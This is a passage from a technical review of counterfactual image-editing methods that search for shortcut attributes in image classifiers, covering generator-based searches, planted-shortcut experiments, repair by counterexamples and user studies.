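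## Methods that search for the attributes a classifier uses

An investigator who chooses which attributes to edit will miss any shortcut that nobody suspected. A search algorithm instead tries many changes and keeps those that move the classifier's output most. People then work out what changed.

A search has to avoid two kinds of edit that don't show which attributes a classifier relies on. The first changes the attribute being classified. For example, turning a woman into a man will change a gender classifier's output whatever the classifier relies on. The second, known as an adversarial example, is a pattern of pixel changes that can change the output but are too small for a person to notice.

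### Choosing from a list of attributes

Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, studied a classifier that sorts CelebA's celebrity photographs into young and old. They edited the photographs with AttGAN, the editor that takes a list of attribute labels, and let an optimiser set the labels. It could change twelve of them but not the label for age itself, since it would then simply have aged the face. The optimiser minimised

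*λ* × (classifier's error, taking the desired answer as correct) + (total pixel difference from the original).

The first term pushes the picture towards the desired answer, and the second keeps it close to the original photograph. The number *λ* sets the balance between them.

Liu and colleagues started with three women whom the classifier labelled young and searched for changes that would make it label them old. All three resulting pictures had glasses. They then checked the training data and found that glasses were much more common among people labelled old, which would explain how the classifier came to rely on them. In a second test, on two men labelled old, they searched for changes that would move the classifier's output toward young and for changes that would move it further toward old. Hair attributes mattered most in this test.

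Five faces are too few to show how often glasses or hair determine the classifier's output. The pixel term also affects which attribute the optimiser changes. For example, adding glasses and greying the hair might each raise the score for "old" by 0.4, but the glasses might alter 3% of the pixels and the grey hair 20%. The optimiser would add glasses because this changes fewer pixels, even though the classifier relies equally on both. Somebody also had to write the list of twelve attributes, so the search could reveal an unexpected attribute only if it was on that list.

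### Searching for a direction

*Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) looks for biased attributes without a predefined list of attributes. The method searches a generator's latent space for a direction *w* along which the classifier's output varies as much as possible. The optimiser adjusts only *w*, keeping the generator and classifier fixed.

To score a direction, they take a random code, move it along *w* in equal steps, generate an image at each step, and run the classifier on all *N* images. If the outputs are *P₁* to *P_N*, the first part of the loss is

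*L_V* = −log [(|*P₂* − *P₁*| + … + |*P_N* − *P_{N−1}*|) / (*N* − 1)].

For example, outputs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 have an average step of 0.14, which gives a loss of about 2.0. An average step of 0.01 would give a loss of about 4.6. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a direction that raises the score for one face and lowers it for another still counts as influential, whereas the two changes would cancel in the sensitivity.

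With this loss alone, the search would find the target attribute itself, because changing gender, for example, changes a gender classifier's output the most. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty for overlap between *w* and the target attribute's direction, which they fit from labels. The investigator can add the directions of other known attributes to the penalty so that the search finds a new one.

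The penalty has a serious drawback, because a shortcut is by definition correlated with the target. In the earlier example with hair length and jaw shape, the penalty steers the search away from hair length alone and towards a mixture that lengthens the hair while making the jaw more masculine. A person looking at those faces might not recognise hair length as the cause. The search is better suited to attributes that are only weakly correlated with the target.

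Li and Xu tested the method in 480 settings in which they knew the answer. They used two simple image datasets, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and dSprites (drawn shapes), and trained each classifier on data in which a chosen attribute went with the target 90% of the time. They then measured the cosine similarity between the direction they found and the attribute's true direction, which is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

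They also trained gender classifiers on CelebA and on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. Nobody knows what these classifiers truly rely on, so the substitute for the true answer was whichever of age, smiling, glasses and pose changed the classifier's output most. The last column of the table gives the average similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction, which follows from the number of dimensions.

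| Images | Numbers in the latent code | Similarity to the attribute sought | Similarity to the target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 10 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| dSprites | 10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| CelebA | 512 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| FFHQ | 512 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

On the simple images, the method's directions avoided the target, but on average they were no closer to the right attribute than random directions. The rival methods also did no better than chance, and their directions overlapped more with the target. The results vary a lot between settings, so the search may have worked well in some. On FFHQ it clearly did better than chance, but the substitute for the right answer came from the same measure of variation that the search maximises.

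For the FFHQ gender classifier, the search found pose (the direction the head is turned). When Li and Xu added age, glasses, pose and smiling to the penalty, the search found lighting and baldness. Some effects were small, such as a drop in the "male" score from 1.00 to 0.90. The search did not find hair length, which the experiments with chosen attributes had identified as a main influence on gender classifiers. The penalty may be the reason, since hair length is far more closely linked to gender than pose or lighting is.

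They also applied the search to classifiers of objects and scenes, using generators each limited to one kind of image. The score for "cat" varied with the shade of the fur, the score for "bedroom" with the number of beds, and the score for "tower" with whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower. Few investigators would have thought to test for the Eiffel Tower. That result also shows that a search can return both shortcuts and attributes that just mark a typical example of the class, so a person has to judge which is which.

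### Training the generator with the classifier

A search can find only attributes that its generator can produce. For example, a generator trained on photographs of retinas may learn their colour and the pattern of blood vessels but leave out a small lesion. Changing the generator's codes then can't reveal that a classifier relies on the lesion. *Explaining in Style* addresses this problem with StylEx, a system that involves the classifier in the generator's training.

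An encoder turns a photograph into a code, and the generator tries to reproduce the photograph from that code with the classifier's output for the photograph appended. Besides the usual penalties for unrealistic pictures and for differences from the original, the training loss includes a penalty for any difference between the classifier's outputs on the reproduction and the original. For example, if the generator leaves out a lesion that the classifier uses, the two outputs differ and the penalty rises.

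The search that follows, called AttFind, works on the style channels, the thousands of internal multipliers in StyleGAN. To find what makes an age classifier answer "old", it starts with images that the classifier labels young and proceeds as follows:

1. It changes each channel in each direction, one at a time, and records how much the score for "old" rises in every image.
2. It picks the channel and direction with the largest average rise. It ignores any channel that raises the score in both directions.
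3. It removes the images in which this one change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

The third step helps the search find attributes that matter only for some people. If white hair accounts for 600 of 1,000 images, the next round looks only at the other 400, where glasses may have the largest effect. But the search can still miss a dependence, because a channel that raises the score for half the faces and lowers it for the other half has a small average effect and ranks low. The search also favours channels that happened to have large effects on the images searched, so an investigator should measure those effects again on new images.

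The developers then changed up to ten of the selected channels together in 1,000 images and counted how many of the classifier's answers flipped. They compared the full system with one whose generator did not use the classifier.

| Classifier | Answers flipped, generator trained without the classifier | Answers flipped, full system |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
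| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

Involving the classifier made almost no difference for faces, where an ordinary generator already draws most of the features that matter, but it was essential for retinas. Without it, the classifier, which was trained to detect swelling caused by diabetes, labeled every generated retina healthy.

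The 83.2% for gender counts the combined effect of up to ten changes, which may include features that a gender classifier ought to use, so it does not measure how often shortcuts alone flip the classifier's decision. A classifier that relied only on facial structure could produce the same figure. To identify shortcuts, the investigator needs the list of attributes. For perceived age, the first four were skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair.

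Two separate searches therefore found glasses, using different generators and photographs from different sources, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one editing model. It is also a shortcut one would expect in many age classifiers, since older people wear glasses more often.

### Whether people recognise what changed

The StylEx paper reports two user studies that tested whether its attributes make sense to people. In the first, participants watched two animations of one attribute changing and then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would give 50%. With StylEx's attributes, participants were right 98% of the time for perceived age (85% with channels chosen by an earlier, label-based method), 96% for perceived gender (78%), 93% for cats and dogs (65%) and 92% for leaves (91%).

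In the second study, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, all the descriptions had a word in common. This was true of fewer than half the attributes from the earlier method.

These results show that each channel has a consistent, visible effect, which is an achievement for a search that had no attribute labels, but they do not show that this effect is what changed the classifier's output. A participant asked for the single most prominent change will write "glasses" even if the edit also darkened the skin around the eyes, and the classifier may be responding to the darkening.

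Two groups tried to reproduce the work in 2022. The developers could not release their training code, so van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system and loaded the only public trained model, which was for perceived age. They found the same top attributes. This confirms the search procedure but does little to show whether a newly trained generator would lead to the same list. Their user study, with 30 participants, gave 98% for age and 94% for gender.

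Training a new generator was much harder. The original had taken about a week to train on eight graphics processors. Van de Geijn and colleagues found the training unstable even on small images of handwritten digits, and they ran out of time before they could test the effect of involving the classifier. They therefore could not check the contrast between 0% and 100% on retinas.

The other group, van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three datasets at much lower resolution. Their study of 54 people supported the claim that the attributes are distinct and that people can identify them "to a certain degree", though the pictures were too poor for a direct comparison with the original. The group also found that image quality fell as they changed more attributes at once. In the table of flipped answers, a classifier may therefore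 be reacting partly to an unnatural picture after ten simultaneous changes.

### Can a generator trained on the classifier give independent evidence?

StylEx uses the classifier to help train its generator, then uses the generator's pictures as evidence about the classifier. This evidence could be misleading because the penalty on the classifier's output is low for any picture that gets the right score, however the generator achieves it. Suppose the retinal generator learns to draw a visible lesion and a faint texture whenever the disease score is high, and one channel controls both. People will see the lesion and name it, while the classifier may be responding to the texture. The penalties for unrealistic and inaccurate pictures discourage such a texture but do not rule it out.

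The second problem is that the generator receives the classifier's score as an input. Each style channel is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs and this score, so a channel can come to represent the score. Changing that channel would alter everything that tends to accompany a high score in the training images, much as moving along an attribute direction fitted to correlated data alters the correlated attributes too.

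Despite both problems, the classifier did give a different answer for the edited picture, and only the description of the edit is in doubt. An investigator can test the description by making the same edit with a generator trained without the classifier, or by looking for real photographs that differ in the named attribute. For faces, the simplest course is to leave the classifier out of the generator's training, since this lowers the share of flipped answers by less than one percentage point.

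A generator trained without the retinal classifier drew no diseased retinas, so it can't be used to check that classifier's attributes. The evidence must come from outside the system instead. The top attributes for retinas and leaves reportedly matched known signs of disease, which a meaningless texture would not have done.

In another method, Wehrheim et al. train the generator and the classifier separately, then fit a linear mapping between their internal representations. They applied this to networks that classify gender and ethnicity and were trained on different photographs from the generator. Because the classifier cannot influence what the generator can draw, this method avoids the problem of hidden textures but has the problem of missing lesions again.

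### Diffusion models

From about 2022, most new search methods used diffusion models. DVCE and DiME (both 2022) and ACE (2023) steer denoising with the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change each part of the picture to raise the score for the desired class. Following the gradient on the pixels alone usually produces an adversarial example. The diffusion model is meant to prevent this by keeping the picture realistic at every step.

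Bender and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, so they had a stake in the outcome. DiME and ACE took roughly 30 to 50 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. When tested on a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA photographs, both methods mostly changed its answer through faint, low-contrast alterations. Only about a fifth of the DiME edits that changed the classifier's answer also changed the answer of a second classifier trained to imitate it, which suggests that most of them exploited quirks of the first network.

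TIME (2024) needs no gradients and is much faster. But like other methods of its kind, it uses a single edit for each classifier, which moves every image directly across the boundary between the classes. If blond hair often appears with make-up and female faces in the training data, and the classifier relies on all three, the edit changes all three. The investigator then cannot tell which change flipped the classifier's prediction.

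### DiDAE: one direction at a time

DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), the method that Bender and colleagues published in October 2026, takes its possible edits from a dictionary. It starts with a large general-purpose image network such as CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions and which turns any image into a list of numbers *z*. The dictionary is a set of directions in the space of these lists. Ideally, each corresponds to one recognisable property, such as a water jet or graffiti. If *c* is the amount of a direction *v* present in the image and *c′* is the new amount, the edited list is

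*z′* = *z* + (*c′* − *c*)*v*.

A diffusion model then generates an image from *z′*. It reuses the noise recovered from the original image, which preserves much of what *z* does not encode, such as the layout.

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), an earlier version of the work, set the length of the step by reversing the sign of *c*. This fixed rule changes some images too little and makes others unnatural. DiDAE instead finds the smallest and largest amounts of the direction in a set of real images and moves to one of these limits. This keeps each amount within its normal range, though its combination with the rest of the picture may still be unusual.

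The dictionary can come from labels, but for a search the interesting case is one learned without them. Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP. Drawing every possible edit of every image would be wasteful, so they narrow the field in stages:

1. They fit a simple formula that predicts the classifier's score from the amounts of the 6,144 directions. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining directions become the candidates.
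2. For each image and candidate, they calculate whether the largest permitted edit would change the formula's answer.
3. If it would, they generate the edited picture and run the real classifier on it.
4. If the real answer changes too, they feed the picture back into CLIP and check that the amount of the direction moved the right way. Only then do they count a verified flip.

The second stage calculates how far to move the image along *v* to reach the boundary between the two classes. If the formula's score is *P*, positive for one class and negative for the other, and each unit of movement along *v* changes the score by *g*, the required step is −*P*/*g*. For example, if *P* is 1.2 and *g* is −0.4, the edit has to add 3 units. If the image already has 0.5 units and the largest amount in real images is 2.8, the edit can add only 2.3, so the method skips this direction for this image.

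The later stages change the ranking a lot. In one test, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats using pictures in which only the fireboats had water jets. The water-jet direction had 444 predicted flips, of which 92 passed every check. A direction that an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 of them passed every check. Water jets came first in the final ranking. The test favoured the method, because they had selected the training pictures using the same dictionary direction that the search had to find.

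### Railway tracks

The search that found railway tracks was run on a classifier of freight and passenger cars with no deliberately planted shortcut. The top direction, labelled "bin", changed the body of the car, which the classifier should rely on. Tracks came next, with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a spurious cue for freight cars. The method recovered this known shortcut without any prior information about it, which is some reason to take the finding about tracks seriously.

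The contents of the edited pictures weaken the case. The tracks edit often recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails to it, and many of the results contained no car at all. The classifier labeled these empty tracks as freight cars. This shows that it associates a view down the rails with freight cars, but an empty track has no correct label. The pictures do not establish whether rails would outweigh the appearance of a plainly visible car.

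Real photographs suggest that they rarely do. The classifier misclassified 1 of the 28 freight cars and 1 of the 17 passenger cars in test pictures with tracks. The researchers then retrained it on edited pictures that kept their original labels, to teach it to ignore the tracks. Average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which is consistent with a small dependence on the tracks. However, so few test pictures contained tracks that a handful of answers could account for much of the gain.

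Editing one direction at a time can also hide a shortcut when the classifier relies on redundant attributes, even if the edit is perfect. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier for blond hair on data in which hair colour almost always went with gender, so it relied on both. When an edit changed only the hair colour, the face still supported the original answer, and the classifier's answer flipped about half the time. Changing several attributes together can help reveal such a dependence. StylEx can add attributes one after another until the answer flips, and in one picture of a sick leaf it took three changes, each with a small effect of its own. DiDAE can move two directions together. However, a flip caused by combined changes no longer identifies a single cause.

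### What no search can find

A search cannot reveal an attribute that its generator cannot produce. The clearest case is the retinal generator trained without the classifier, whose limitations caused its 0% flip rate. A search would also miss fine skin texture if the generator makes only small images, or traces of a particular camera if the generator smooths them away. A dictionary further limits the search. DiDAE considers only directions that help predict the classifier's score from CLIP's numbers, so it misses anything the classifier uses that CLIP does not record.

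Regenerating the photographs without editing them can reveal some of these gaps. If the classifier labels every diseased retina healthy after the generator redraws it, the generator has lost something the classifier uses. But similar outputs do not prove that the generator preserved everything the classifier uses. A gender classifier that uses both skin texture and hair may give the same answer after the texture is lost, because the hair is still there.

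The search can also find attributes that people cannot name. The investigator sees the classifier's answer change within each pair of pictures but cannot say what the pairs have in common. Bender and colleagues report several dictionary directions of this kind, which passed their checks but had labels too vague to act on. The check in the fourth stage confirms that a number in CLIP changed, but that number need not correspond to any single property a person would recognise. Such a direction is still evidence that the classifier depends on something, but until somebody works out what that is, the developer cannot tell which photographs to collect or whether the dependence is a shortcut.

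## Experiments in which a shortcut is planted

When a search finds that an age classifier relies on glasses, there is no known right answer to check the finding against. Experimenters can create one by planting a shortcut. They train one classifier on data in which the target attribute almost always occurs with another attribute, and a comparison classifier on data without that link. For example, if the target is blond hair and almost all the blond people in the biased data are women, a good test should find that the biased classifier depends on gender and that the comparison classifier depends on it little or not at all.

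A classifier trained on data with a planted correlation doesn't always learn to rely on it. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, colour had no true effect on the classifier's output when the link between colour and orientation was 60/40. Experimenters therefore need to check separately that the classifier picked up the shortcut, usually by measuring its accuracy on real pictures that break the pattern, such as photographs of blond men.

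### Hair colour and gender

In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) trained two networks to tell black hair from blond. The comparison network learned from all CelebA photographs of people with either hair colour, and the biased one learned only from those of black-haired men and blond women. To edit a photograph, they encoded it and adjusted its latent code in small steps until the classifier's prediction flipped. A penalty kept the edited image close to the original, as in Liu and colleagues' search.

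A separate network then classified the gender of the edited face, and they counted how often it differed from the gender of the original. They had adjusted this network so that its error rate was the same for black-haired and blond people, because a bias toward classifying blond people as women would have been enough to produce the expected result.

Apparent gender changed in 17.0% of the edits for the comparison classifier and 43.2% of those for the biased one.

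| Starting face | Gender changed, comparison classifier | Gender changed, biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |

In the biased classifier's training data, blond people were women and black-haired people were men. Turning a black-haired man "blond" should therefore tend to make him a woman, and turning a blond woman "black-haired" should tend to make her a man. The rows for these two changes are the ones that rose. If the biased classifier had merely been easier to disturb, the other two rows should have risen as well.

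The 45.5% for the comparison classifier is hard to interpret. Its training data also linked blond hair to women, because blond men are rare in CelebA (the published rates imply that only about 6% of the blond starting faces were men). The classifier may have learned a weaker version of the same shortcut, or the generator may have learned to associate blond hair with women and changed the gender for that reason. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. But both classifiers used the same generator, so the generator alone does not explain the difference between the columns.

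The accuracies also show that the biased classifier relied only partly on the planted shortcut and must still have used hair colour a great deal. It was right on 91.6% of the validation photographs, compared with 99.3% for the comparison classifier. A classifier that used gender alone would have scored about 68% if those photographs had the same mix of people as the edited ones.

### Smiling and gender

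A year later, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, ran a similar comparison with smile detectors. All the smiling faces in the biased training data were male, while the comparison data had an even mix of genders. Their generator takes a photograph and a requested classifier score and produces a version of the face that should receive that score. By raising the requested score in steps from 0 to 1, a user can see how the face changes. The generator's training penalises unrealistic faces, scores that differ from the requested one, and failure to recover the original when the change is reversed.

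| Requested answer | Gender changed, comparison classifier | Gender changed, biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 7% | 12% |
| Not smiling | 8% | 35% |

The test separates the classifiers clearly when smiles are removed but only slightly when they are added. When the request was "not smiling", 82% of the faces edited for the biased classifier looked female, but when it was "smiling", only 52% looked male. An investigator who only added smiles might have missed the shortcut, even though it held without exception in the training data.

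Singla and colleagues trained a separate generator for each classifier. They note that a generator trained on biased pictures will reproduce the bias, so some of the 35% may come from the generator rather than the classifier. xGEMs, the method of Joshi and colleagues, is less exposed to this problem because it uses the same generator for each classifier, but its pictures were worse. When Singla and colleagues applied it to smiling, the faces were blurred, and a face-recognition network matched none of them to the original person. The network matched 85% of the faces from their own generator.

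They also asked paid workers to say what was changing in the edited series, "smile" or "smile and gender". For the biased classifier, the workers chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time. The published accuracy of 93.75% is misleading as a measure of bias detection because it counts "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers. The change of gender was gradual and easy to overlook. It was much clearer next to the series for the comparison classifier, but as they point out, someone auditing a real system would not have an unbiased version for comparison.

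### Edits that only fool one network

A flipped answer can also mean nothing at all about hair or gender, because the edit may be an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one network. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, propose a check for this. They train a second network to imitate the outputs of the classifier under test, starting from different random weights. If the classifier relies on a copyright tag, its imitator should rely on the tag too, since it cannot otherwise reproduce the outputs. It should not share every accidental weakness. The non-adversarial rate is

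(edits that flip both networks) ÷ (edits that flip the classifier under test).

They planted such a tag in CelebA photographs, making it more opaque on smiling faces than on unsmiling ones. They then compared four search methods, including the diffusion methods described earlier (ACE and DiME) and FastDiME, a quicker version of DiME.

| Method | Answers flipped | Non-adversarial rate | Photographs where both networks flipped |
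|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |

The last column is the product of the other two. DiME's flip rate was nearly as high as SCE's, but about seven in eight of DiME's flips did not carry over to the imitator.

SCE, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, is their own method. They designed it around three requirements for an explanation, which they took from a 1993 paper on expert systems. Fidelity means that an edit should reflect how the classifier behaves in general, not a local accident. Understandability means that it should change few recognisable things. Sufficiency means that the set of edits should be varied enough to reveal the different attributes the classifier uses. The method has a step for each:

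1. It trains a smoothed copy of the classifier, and follows the copy's gradient instead of the original's. It passes this gradient through a diffusion model, which suppresses changes that would make the picture unrealistic.
2. After every step, it restores the original pixels wherever the picture has changed little.
3. Once it has an edit that flips the original classifier, it locks the changes that edit made and searches again, which forces the next edit to use something else.

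For a person with a hat and a bow tie, SCE might remove the bow tie in one edit and the hat in another. On a simple test set of coloured squares, SCE flipped every answer with the smoothed copy and 2% without it. Removing the diffusion model lowered the non-adversarial rate from 96% to 41%.

The non-adversarial rate favours SCE somewhat, because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the score depends on another. Adversarial patterns can also transfer between networks that have learned the same task, so a high rate does not rule them out, and a low rate may mean that the imitator failed to learn the original's shortcut. The rate can filter out flips that are probably worthless, but a person still has to look at the rest to see what the edit changed. The result also depends on the network. When Bender and colleagues planted the same tag in a vision transformer, a different type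 of network, SCE flipped 66.5% of the answers with a non-adversarial rate of 63.9%.

### Repair as a further test

If a hair-colour classifier relies on gender, then teaching it to ignore gender should make it more accurate on real photographs of blond men. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use this idea to correct classifiers, in a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its audience.)

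Suppose the search starts with a picture of a blond woman and changes the classifier's answer to "not blond" by making her look like a man while leaving her hair blond. A teacher, who may be a person or another network, compares the two pictures and judges that the hair has not changed. The edited picture keeps the label "blond" and goes into the training data. If the hair did change, the picture is left out. After many such additions, the training data contain many pictures of blond men, and the classifier is trained on the enlarged set.

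Retraining the classifier and then testing it on real photographs gives evidence that the edits alone cannot. If the edits had changed the classifier's predictions only through traces left by the generator, retraining would make it ignore those traces, and its accuracy on real blond men should hardly change.

They report accuracy averaged over four groups, which for hair colour are blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women, so each group counts equally however rare it is. The planted links were very strong, with a correlation of 0.96, and each dataset had 1,000 images. The follicle images, which show egg-bearing structures in rat ovaries, have a natural shortcut instead. Mature follicles tend to be bigger, but the correct criterion is the number of cell layers.

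| Target attribute / shortcut | Before | After adding random variations | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square / of its background | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling / copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair / gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue / hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of follicle / its size | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The middle column is a useful control, in which the added variations came from the same kind of diffusion model but were not aimed at the classifier's weaknesses. Extra generated pictures alone therefore do not account for the improvement. In another control, a teacher that accepted and rejected edits at random reduced the squares classifier to chance accuracy. This result is less informative, since wrong labels would harm any classifier.

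The weak point in most of these experiments is that the teacher was a network trained on additional data without the planted link, so the corrected classifier was indirectly learning from data outside its own training set. CFKD also raised accuracy when the correlation was zero. Bender and colleagues infer that it must have removed other, unknown shortcuts, but the teacher's additional training data would also explain the rise. A rise in average accuracy is therefore some support for a diagnosis, and a rise in accuracy on the group that the shortcut harmed is better support. The best evidence would come from repeating the original edit after retraining and finding that the classifier no longer responds. Bender and colleagues show this with example pictures, in which the search altered make-up before the repair and hair colour after it, but they don't measure how often this happened.

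In a version of the squares experiment with a weaker link, a human teacher also improved the classifier, though less than the unbiased network did. This makes it more believable that the procedure would work in real use, where no unbiased network is available.

### A general-purpose generator

Most of these searches need a generator trained on the same biased pictures as the classifier. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) instead uses pretrained diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3 for faces and PathLDM for tissue. It otherwise resembles SCE, using a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide the search and masks to keep the edits small and varied.

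They planted a link between blond hair and gender in one dataset, and between cancer and hospital in a second, where all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Slides from the two hospitals differ in colour, so a network can use the tint instead of the cells. Besides the non-adversarial rate, they measured the gain from repair, the share of the classifier's errors that CFKD removed. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, errors fall from 40% to 30% and the gain is 25%.

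| Method | Hair and gender: non-adversarial rate | Hair and gender: gain | Tissue and hospital: non-adversarial rate | Tissue and hospital: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 38.8% | 13.4% | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 19.5% | 21.7% | 47.8% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 68.5% | 13.6% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 98.9% | 15.0% | 95.3% | 22.2% |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | 100.0% | 21.6% | 75.8% | 47.9% |

The tissue result is the strongest evidence for a general-purpose generator. Zeid and Bender attribute it to the wider range of images PathLDM learned from, which fits the earlier warning about training the generator on the classifier's own data. But the methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the generator's effect.

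On the faces, DiME's gain was as large as SCE-LITE-HQ's, although four-fifths of DiME's flips failed to carry over. The remaining fifth may have been enough to teach the classifier about gender, or training on relabelled adversarial pictures may have made the network more stable in general. Either way, the two measures rank the methods differently, and a good repair doesn't prove that most of the edits used for it were meaningful.

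The non-adversarial rate also favors their method here more than it appears to, because the network that determines whether a flip counts was trained in much the same way as the one that guides the search. For blond hair without a planted link, switching from the classifier's own gradient to the smoothed copy's raised the rate from 44% to 87%, and some of that increase may only reflect this similarity in training.

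### Two validation pictures per rare group

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of correcting a classifier, under conditions meant to resemble medical practice. In the main version of each dataset, 98% of one class had the shortcut attribute and 98% of the other class lacked it. Each of the two groups of exceptions made up only 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images.

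| Planted shortcut | Ordinary validation accuracy | Validation accuracy averaged over groups | Test accuracy averaged over groups | Test accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 97.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Copyright tag | 94.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 92.0% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Hospital | 99.0% | 75.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

These results are for the classifiers before any correction. The tissue classifier had almost perfect accuracy in ordinary validation but misclassified more than 90% of images in its worst group. Averaging accuracy over groups gives a better warning, but with two images in a group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. The tissue classifier's validation average was almost 20 points too high.

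This matters a great deal for correction methods with many settings to tune. A developer who tries dozens of settings and keeps the one with the best validation average may keep one that scored well by chance. CFKD doesn't use the rare groups at this stage, because it chooses the version whose new edits the teacher most often accepts as real changes of the target attribute. But an investigator who wants to use repair as evidence still needs enough real pictures from the rare groups to measure whether the repair worked. Delzer and Bender, for example, had 4,850 test photographs per group for smiling and 1,700 for tissue.

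CFKD had the highest group average in six of nine settings and the second highest in two more. It raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2% for the copyright tag and from 38.2% to 52.1% for gender. RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to the shortcut's direction in its activations, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy for gender, at 55.8%. Both sides had an advantage, since the other methods used true labels for the shortcut attribute and CFKD used a teacher trained on unbiased data.

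The study is a useful comparison of methods but adds little independent confirmation of CFKD, because it shares two authors with the CFKD paper and reports identical group averages for CFKD on the five datasets above. The starting figures for the follicle classifier do differ, at 65.9% in the CFKD paper and 72.5% here.

In a version of the tissue data where only one group was rare, CFKD left the average accuracy across groups unchanged at 75.4%, while retraining the last layer on a small balanced set of real images raised it to 81.8%. The classifier clearly had a problem with the rare group, where its accuracy was 42.1%. A failed repair is therefore poor evidence that a classifier never used the shortcut.

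Delzer and Bender also tried to find the rare groups without labels, by computing a heat map for each image and sorting the maps into clusters. They report no results using labels from these clusters for four of the nine datasets, including both that involve gender. Where the clustering worked, it sometimes took so much adjustment that they doubt whether someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated it.

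### Whether people can see the planted shortcut

The gain from repair measures how useful the edits are to a teacher who already knows the right answer, but an investigator looking at edited pictures usually doesn't know it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people with no prior knowledge could find planted shortcuts, and whether generated counterfactuals helped them.

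One experiment used pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. Colour and block shape were deliberately linked to the animal. Colour helped to identify the animal when the legs were in an ambiguous middle position. Block shape matched the leg position when it was clear, but gave no extra information in the ambiguous cases. Background and posture had no link to the animal.

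Because the researchers drew the pictures themselves, they could redraw any of them with one attribute changed and measure what the classifier relied on. They then showed each participant one of three kinds of explanation. Some saw counterfactuals, in rows where an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. Others saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score, with no generated images. A third group saw pictures with highlighted regions that an algorithm had identified as "concepts". Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

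| Attribute | Answers flipped by redrawing | Share of the change in score that follows the attribute | Right answers with sorted pictures | Right answers with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (target) | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour (planted) | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape (planted) | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background (no link) | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% |
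| Posture (no link) | about 3.5% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Overall, people were right 84.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the sorted pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the highlighted concepts, they were right only about 32% of the time. The study began with 240 people, and 192 remained after the researchers removed those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

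Although the totals were similar, counterfactuals helped people find the colour shortcut, which the simple display was worst at revealing. They also led more people to blame the background, which the classifier ignored. When Sixt and colleagues measured the edited pictures with another network, the background had changed about a tenth as much as the colour. Some participants noticed this change and reasonably concluded that the background mattered. This happened even though the generator was the classifier itself, run backwards, and so matched it perfectly.

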